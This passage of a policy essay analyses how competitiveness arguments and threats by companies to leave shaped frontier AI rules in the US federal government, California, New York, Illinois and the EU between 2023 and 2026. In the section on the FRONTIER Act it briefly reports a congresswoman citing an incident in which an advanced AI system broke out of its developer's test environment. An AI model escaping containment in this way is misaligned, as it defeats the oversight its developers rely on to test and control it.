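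Another of Axios's sources gave the most serious alternative explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and saw the order as "something doomers wanted". This fits his record. On this view, he would have disliked the order regardless of China, and cited China because it was the most respectable public reason. That doesn't explain why he signed almost the same text twelve days later, unless other pressures had grown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted it signed, and Bannon's letter had warned Trump that part of his base did too. The two explanations also overlap, since a president who dislikes regulation will readily believe that it helps China.

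Commercial interest is a weaker explanation than it seems, even though Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build advanced models. The review would have applied only to the models most capable of cyberattacks, which in May were mainly those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies supported it. A purely selfish competitor might have welcomed a delay that affected its rivals first. Musk and Zuckerberg may have expected their own models to reach the threshold soon, or disliked officials helping to choose who gets early access.

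The calls therefore changed fairly little. They caused a twelve-day delay and cut perhaps sixty days from a voluntary window. The drafters made the bigger concession before Sacks called, when they ruled out licensing. This resembles Charles Lindblom's account of officials scaling back proposals in advance to suit business. But Wiles gave a different reason for rejecting Hassett's idea, and nobody outside the White House can tell how much China influenced the drafting.

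### Security pushes the other way

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the administration used export control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Fable 5 had been open to the public, so according to Bullock this was in practice an order to withdraw it. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House acted after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with Bessent. Two weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. No American company had launched a frontier model that way before.

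The fear of foreign adversaries can support either policy. People who worry that China will build better AI want American developers to move faster, while people who worry that Chinese spies or criminals will use American AI want to keep the best models away from them. A model that can break into computers makes the second worry much more pressing, as Mythos did for several of Trump's advisers. The administration had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos in the spring, when it still described its policy as voluntary.

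Sacks repeated the China argument in June, writing that Trump had been right to call for a pro-innovation strategy in a global race and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. His case was stronger this time. The May draft offered a voluntary review with a fixed limit, while the June controls kept finished products off the market with no published standard for getting them back. Chinese developers faced no such block. Two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, so withholding American models denied hackers less than officials might have hoped.

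The argument had helped to postpone a mild order, but it did not prevent a later, harsh one. On June 26 the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, but it kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic's work with the government for the partial release and did not mention competition in the passage Axios quotes. These two cases suggest, but can't establish, that the argument works best when officials see no urgent danger. In both, a few executives who could reach senior officials directly seem to have mattered more than any formal process.

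Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, thinks the two episodes are connected. He told Politico that because officials had dismissed the risks, there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", and they overreacted when the danger became obvious. Khan served the administration whose policies Trump scrapped, so he has a reason to see it this way. But in May, before the controls, Frazier and Rozenshtein had similarly predicted that killing the order would leave access to models to case-by-case decisions, and that a White House under pressure would then overreach. Even the signed order came too late to test this properly, since agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework.

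The controls also changed what companies wanted. One senior AI executive described the situation as "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas, who runs public policy for a software industry association, said that there was "a real need for a formal process". Investors worried that AI laboratories would lose value if the government could hold back their best products. Some companies were afraid to lobby for clearer rules in case the White House retaliated with more export controls. This illustrates Culpepper's point that firms depend on governments too, since the government could cut these companies off from their own customers within a day.

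### The bills in Congress

On June 4, two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill.

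The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while states could still regulate how people use AI. In return, Congress would impose federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

- They would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
- Before each release, they would have to disclose which risks they had assessed and what they had found.
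- Licensed outside auditors would check them every six months, with full access to records and staff.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million each per day.

The duties would expire after three years along with the preemption, unless Congress renewed both.

Bullock calls the draft bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. His main objection is to the preemption clause. It uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which existing preemption laws don't, so no one can be sure how many state laws courts would strike down. He would accept a straight exchange of the state frontier safety laws for federal ones. He adds that auditors could find a developer's precautions inadequate and still have no clear power to make it act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition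 to the draft from industry, civil society and labor groups.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets requirements by developer size. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, must publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also submit to assessments by licensed verification bodies. The bill would let officials raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

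The bill defines a developer to include any company operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". On its face, it is therefore a market-access rule that would also cover Chinese sellers above the thresholds, which partly answers the complaint that safety rules burden only American firms.

The sponsors used competitiveness to sell the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, quotes him as saying that it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an incident that week in which an advanced system had broken out of its developer's test environment. She said that both innovation and guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". These are slogans, but Republicans had used nearly the same language a year earlier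 to support a ban with no federal safety rules attached.

Senate Republicans went further. By September, Thune and Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the government would also gain the power to stop the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. Like the other proposals, the bill would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, and the account relies on aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks, so the details may have changed since. Cruz, who had led the Senate campaign for the 2025 ban, was now discussing something close to the approval power that Sacks had spent the year opposing. In the same week, Senators Josh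 Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since its introduction, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

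Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and their candidates for Senate leader are competing partly on AI. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. He also wants stronger export controls, so he accepts that China is a rival without concluding that safety rules should be light. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, to whom Van Hollen sent his plan, has gone further and asked colleagues in a letter to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human direction (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

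Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Hawley's bill and the Thune–Cruz talks suggest that getting four is possible. Trump hasn't committed to any of the bills, and a veto would leave federal policy dependent on a voluntary order that he or a successor could replace at any time.

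## What happened when AI companies warned they would leave California?

In 2024, California's SB 1047 drew the best-known warnings in AI policy that companies would leave the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill that February. The legislature passed it, but the governor did not sign what would have been the country's first law on the safety of frontier models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by spending more than $10 million on further training of a covered model.

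The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to do three things before training a model: protect it from theft, publish a redacted safety plan and make sure they could shut it down completely. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a weapons attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Annual outside compliance audits would begin in 2026, and developers would have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

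The attorney general could also sue for damages. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or threatened public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum fine would be $50 million, then $150 million. Wiener often pointed out that the large laboratories had already promised to test their models, but they faced no fine for breaking those voluntary promises.

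### The warnings of 2024

Google predicted the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders wrote that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

On August 21, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI never wrote that it would move itself, so nobody could later accuse it of bluffing. It also quoted a stronger warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren cited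 Meta's recent decision to withhold some models from Europe as evidence.

OpenAI spent more of the letter arguing that Congress, instead of the states, should handle the national security questions that frontier models raise. The letter mentioned China once, where OpenAI argued that federal rules would help America keep its advantage over that country. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He agreed that Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would.

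The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for the website warning that SB 1047 would help China, emphasized both relocation and competition with China. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, predicted that most startups would "simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries". Midha also called the bill "asymmetric warfare against ourselves" at a time when hostile countries were not slowing down, and urged Californians to call their assembly members. In a letter to Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said California might lose developers to places including China. The firm didn't explain why a developer leaving to avoid a safety rule would choose China, which reviews AI services before release.

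The firm's claims about startups were also weak. The $100 million threshold excluded most startups. The firm answered that several of its startups had raised more than that, but a company rarely spends everything it raises on training one model. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model. In the version that passed, only people who trained a covered model, or spent heavily on training one further, counted as developers.

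*Lies and deception*, Lovely's critical account of the campaign, reports that the firm also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. This makes it hard to say how much the warnings achieved by themselves.

### Could a company have escaped by moving?

On July 1, before OpenAI made its exit warning, Wiener (2024) had already addressed the argument in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. On this reading, the bill set a condition for access to the California market, and a laboratory could not have escaped it by moving to Austin.

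Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, arguing that state laws presumably stop at the state's borders, so a developer could avoid the bill by leaving. The bill's text gives the firm some support, because it defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, without mentioning sales, offices or business in California.

No court had to decide whether SB 1047 would have applied to developers outside California. The duties tied to release probably would have bound those who sold there, because offering a model to Californians is something a company does in California. The duties that came before training would have been harder to apply to a laboratory in Texas. The firm was therefore partly right about the bill's reach, but it also argued in its letter that the bill unlawfully burdened commerce between states, which fits poorly with the claim that outside developers could ignore it. Lawyers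 often argue in the alternative like this. The firm didn't ask in its letter for a clause covering anyone who did business in California, which would have settled the matter.

Wiener also said that people had predicted privacy and climate rules would drive companies out, and that "It never works out that way". That is too strong, since Andreessen Horowitz could name companies that had left, including Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. But according to a headline that Andreessen Horowitz itself cited, Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved because of costs and recruitment. California still had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies after these departures, by the count Newsom later used.

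### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the size threshold. Rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored where and how people used a system, so a large model would face strict standards even when it did something basic. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

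Newsom mentioned competitiveness only in passing in his veto message, citing the risk of curtailing innovation and the need to avoid "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". He did not mention China or companies leaving, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress didn't act. But he began by praising the state's AI industry and counting its leading companies. Lindblom's theory predicts that officials will worry about losing such companies, and an official with that worry would not have to state it in a veto message.

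The law that Newsom signed exactly a year later, SB 53, is better evidence of what mattered to him. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, adds a test based on the developer's revenue, and applies however people use the model. So neither the size threshold nor the failure to consider how a model is used can have been enough to make him reject a law. SB 53 leaves out the most burdensome duties, as a governor worried about industry would have wanted. But Newsom may instead have thought that a crude threshold was acceptable for a disclosure rule but not for one that could lead to lawsuits.

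Newsom followed up on his request for evidence by appointing a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its objections to SB 1047 while there was still time to amend it (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

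Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had also urged a veto, while Elon Musk supported the bill. Brice cites a YouGov poll that month in which nearly 80% of voters nationally were in favor. The governor still vetoed it, perhaps because voters who tell a pollster they support a rule seldom punish a governor for vetoing it.

### What was left in SB 53

Wiener also wrote SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

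| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Liability | Reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk, damages, and fines tied to training cost | No new liability for harm; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
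| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Disclosure | Redacted safety plan and audit report | Safety plan and a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

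For the $500 million model, the largest fine falls from $150 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 requires more than SB 1047 in only a few places, such as the report on each new model and the regular confidential summaries to the state of risks from models a company uses internally.

Some of the differences arose during SB 53's passage. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an earlier draft required yearly audits from 2030. The committee analysis lists the removal of audits among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped protection for contractors. So opponents won large concessions on an already mild bill, including the removal of an audit requirement that was more than four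 years from taking effect.

Anthropic is the only frontier developer that the committee names as a supporter of SB 53. In 2024 it had won changes to SB 1047 and then declined to support or oppose it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Some of these positions may predate the last round of cuts. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, according to a Project Liberty newsletter summarizing Politico's reporting. Executives at the biggest companies mostly worried about having to follow different laws in different states.

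SB 53 was easier for developers to support because it mostly turned existing promises into law. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the bill as a way to create "a level playing field" by making voluntary commitments compulsory. A company that already publishes a safety plan spends very little to comply, and it benefits if competitors have to publish theirs.

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has made any developer leave, because a company can move for several reasons at once, or keep its headquarters and hire new staff elsewhere. Four weeks after Newsom signed the law, OpenAI, which had predicted an exodus in 2024, promised to keep its headquarters in California.

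### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI made that promise to settle a dispute about charity law. It had begun as a nonprofit in 2015, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on restructuring it around a new for-profit company. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labor unions wanted Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to block the plan. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, was also reviewing the plan, and either state could sue or set conditions.

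During the dispute, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state got in the way (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not threaten to leave. These accounts are compatible, since executives can discuss a move without planning one. But Bonta could infer from the report that a move was possible, so it could have the effect of an exit threat even though OpenAI never made one.

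Leaving California would not have gained OpenAI much. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could still have pursued it, because his office supervises nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold charitable assets in California. Delaware's review would also have continued. California's main risk was economic, because OpenAI employed thousands of people there and put its yearly contribution at more than a billion dollars.

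The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on October 27, 2025. It has two provisions on location:

- The nonprofit and the new company will both have their headquarters in California. This is subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state.

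The memorandum therefore requires notice of a move but does not ban one. Directors who concluded that leaving would serve OpenAI's mission could rely on the exception in the first provision. The attorney general could use the 21 days to hire experts at OpenAI's expense, alert the public or go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give the office a veto or set a penalty. The pledge also covers only headquarters. The memorandum's preamble describes plans for more hiring and office space in California but gives no numbers.

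In return for OpenAI's pledge to stay in California, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, which the company needed far more than the freedom to relocate. OpenAI gave up little, since moving would have meant losing researchers and it had already denied having plans to go. Bonta could present the pledge as an achievement, but it had value only if OpenAI might otherwise have left. The reported discussions about leaving had made that easier to believe.

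California evidently did not accept weaker safety terms in exchange for OpenAI's pledge to stay in the state. Delaware, which had no OpenAI headquarters to lose, obtained almost the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them, including a committee of the nonprofit's board that can halt the release of a model, and includes nothing about location.

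The coalition of critics had asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. It cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after a similar change in the 1990s. Instead, OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control and about 26% of the company, a share worth $130 billion. Orson Aguilar, whose advocacy group belongs to the coalition, saw the deal as proof of the "tremendous influence of a corporation". He may be right about OpenAI's influence in general, but Delaware didn't demand the transfer either, so fear of losing the headquarters probably doesn't explain why California didn't.

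### New York and Illinois follow

Supporters of SB 53 hoped that other states would copy it, and Newsom called it a blueprint for them when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Alex Bores, an assemblymember whom AI super PACs later spent millions to keep out of Congress. The heads of Leading the Future, the largest of these funds, said that the act and laws like it would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. They also warned about jobs and growth. New York has fewer laboratories to lose than California, so a threat to leave would have been less persuasive there.

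New York's legislature first passed the act with an audit requirement. The requirement was dropped after months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Springfield Business Journal reports instead that New York requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The first account seems likelier, since several law firms describe the Illinois audit requirement as the first in the country. Under either account, New York does not require yearly audits. The amended act resembles SB 53 so closely that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template.

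Illinois added the audits that the other two states had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, the audits start a year later, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

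TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That is a fair concern about a new profession, but the law limits it because auditors check whether a company has followed its own published safety framework. Under SB 1047, auditors would have had to assess compliance with all of the bill's safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care.

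The Illinois audit requirement survived partly because the two best-known laboratories didn't fight it. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, which required yearly audits, in 2024, but in May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously. SB 315 was cheaper and more predictable than SB 1047, and there was still no federal law. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, gave another reason for supporting it in Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. If enough big states agreed on similar rules, he said, "you would de facto create a national standard".

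Under industry pressure, California dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, and New York dropped yearly audits. In Illinois, that pressure met opposition from a coalition that included two of the companies the law would bind. Disagreement among the companies may have mattered as much as their total influence, because legislators can more easily dismiss a warning about the industry when part of the industry supports the bill.

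### What matching state laws do to the exit threat

A developer saves less by leaving one state when other states require the same work. In an illustrative case, complying with one state's law costs a developer $3 million a year, mostly to write a safety plan and a report on each new model. If three states accept nearly the same documents, the total might be $3.5 million instead of $9 million. A developer that withdrew from one of the three would save about $250,000 a year and lose every customer there, so its threat to withdraw would be hard to believe.

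Matching laws in other states weaken the threat even if Andreessen Horowitz is right that a state can regulate only developers inside its borders. SB 53, like SB 1047, defines developers without mentioning where they do business, so the same legal question could arise again. On the firm's reading, a laboratory could still avoid SB 53 by leaving California, but it would gain little by moving to New York or Illinois. It would have to find a state without such a law and hope that the state didn't pass one later.

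Similar state laws also weaken the argument that federal preemption is needed to avoid a patchwork of rules. Levi and colleagues still describe an "emerging patchwork", whereas Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes "essentially a national framework". The second description fits the core duties better, since the three states use nearly the same definitions and thresholds. The biggest difference is the Illinois audit. A developer that left Illinois would avoid the full cost of the audit but lose its customers there.

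The template lasts partly because companies find it acceptable. A state that revived SB 1047's liability or shutdown rules would be acting alone. Developers could then repeat their 2024 warnings with a stronger argument, because other states would have a lighter law that the industry already follows.

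## How has competitiveness changed Europe's AI rules?

On May 24, 2023, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union. The EU was finishing the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Altman feared that the draft would put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that class. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes him: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that the company would try.

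Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, answered the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) also quotes him as saying the rules "cannot be bargained". On May 26 Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

Altman's threat to leave Europe was weak because the AI Act sets conditions for selling in the EU, so OpenAI could avoid it only by giving up its European customers. The Decoder (2023) judged that OpenAI never planned to leave those customers to Google. Altman may also have had less to oppose than he suggested. Two weeks earlier, committees of the European Parliament had voted for a draft that put separate duties on models like GPT-4, and Altman told Reuters he had heard that the draft would "get pulled back".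 The final law does not treat general chatbots as high-risk by default, so he got much of what he wanted, but legislators had started moving that way before he spoke.

### An appeal from inside the EU

That autumn the law nearly lost its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and were then called foundation models by negotiators. At a technical meeting on November 9, 2023, national officials opposed any rules for these models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the sudden turn against the rules by France, Germany and Italy to pressure from national AI companies. The French startup Mistral and the German startup Aleph Alpha feared that strict rules would put them far behind American and Chinese competitors.

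Both companies were well placed to persuade their governments. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was advising Mistral. Three days before the meeting, Aleph Alpha had announced more than $500 million in funding, much of it from German industry.

The three governments then wrote a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). Companies would at first have faced no sanctions for breaking the codes, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed California's SB 1047 the following year.

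Breton could dismiss Altman's threat to leave because OpenAI had few European staff or investors to withdraw. Mistral and Aleph Alpha didn't need to make such a threat because they could warn that Europe would never have a leading AI company of its own, and the governments that wanted one had votes on the law.

Those governments still lost on the main point. Under the deal reached in December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. A developer with $20 billion in revenue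 could owe $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

The three governments did win some concessions. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and developers who publish their models openly are exempt from some of the paperwork. The Commission thought at the time that only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini crossed the threshold for the strictest rules, so Mistral was not subject to them at first.

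The warning doesn't fit well with what happened to the two startups. Aleph Alpha gave up competing on large language models in 2024, before the duties applied, and its chief executive said that a European model was no longer enough of a business. The duties didn't stop Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, from raising €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after they took effect, though one well-connected company's success doesn't rule out harm to others.

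### The Draghi report and the request for a pause

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had asked him to write it. Draghi reported that nearly 30% of the European startups that reached a billion-dollar valuation between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks, and he listed the AI Act's computing threshold as a burden on innovation.

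Draghi had no AI company to protect, and the fall in venture investment after the GDPR gives his complaint some support. But he also blamed other things, including a single market still divided by national rules, scarce venture capital, and electricity that cost European companies two to three times as much as American ones. The Commission can rewrite a law more easily than it can lower electricity prices, which may help explain why simplification moved faster than much of his other advice.

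The European Commission made competitiveness its official program. In January 2025 it promised to cut companies' administrative costs by at least 25%, and by 35% for small firms. In February it dropped a proposed directive that would have helped people harmed by AI sue for damages, saying legislators were unlikely to agree on it.

On July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and the high-risk rules, due in August 2026. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules, and argued that a pause would show investors that Europe was serious about competitiveness. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm with a stake in Mistral, backed the group that organized the letter. A trade association whose members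 include Google, Meta and Apple had asked for a pause the week before.

A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause. Draghi himself called for a pause on the high-risk rules in September, and the Commission proposed one on November 19.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The proposal became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

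| Provision | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | None |
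| Fines for breaching those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | None |

Companies had asked for 24 months on everything. They got 16 and 12 on the high-risk rules and nothing on general-purpose models.

The regulation's preamble justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, and without one it has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or risk management means. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. The preamble mentions competitiveness separately, as a reason to write standards that cover both the AI Act and product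 safety law.

Other changes outlast the delay. Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some systems out of the high-risk class, and machinery makers will follow their own industry's law instead of the AI Act's high-risk chapter. Legislators also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material.

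The delay also has a permanent effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. An employer could buy a hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 and keep using it for years without the new safeguards. The exemption matters less for software that changes often, since a major redesign would end it.

Supervision of the largest developers became slightly stronger. The Commission's AI Office already had sole charge of general-purpose models, and now also supervises most systems that a developer or its sister companies build on the developer's own model. But the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code of practice by formal legal act, on the ground that such codes have limited legal force.

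### Products held back and a code refused

Some companies responded to European rules by delaying individual products in the EU while continuing to sell their others. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but brought it to the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU for five months after their American launch in October 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, reached the EU in February 2025, less than three months after its American launch.

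Meta went further in July 2024, announcing that it would not release its next models that handle both images and text in the EU and blaming unpredictable regulation. Its license for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using such models. That hurts European developers more than a short delay hurts users, because they can't legally build on a model that their competitors elsewhere get for free.

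These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act, because its duties on general-purpose models had not yet taken effect when the companies made these decisions, and the laws they cited mostly concerned privacy and competition. They do show that a threat to withhold a product can be genuine.

Companies could also refuse the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. Mistral did too, weeks after its chief executive had asked for a two-year pause. Meta stayed in the European market and has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it must prove its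 compliance in some other way.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government took up the companies' complaints early in 2025. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, rules or fines burden American companies. In April the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the draft code of practice. Five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick visited Brussels and linked lower steel and aluminum tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. In December the US trade office listed European companies, including Mistral, that might face restrictions in return.

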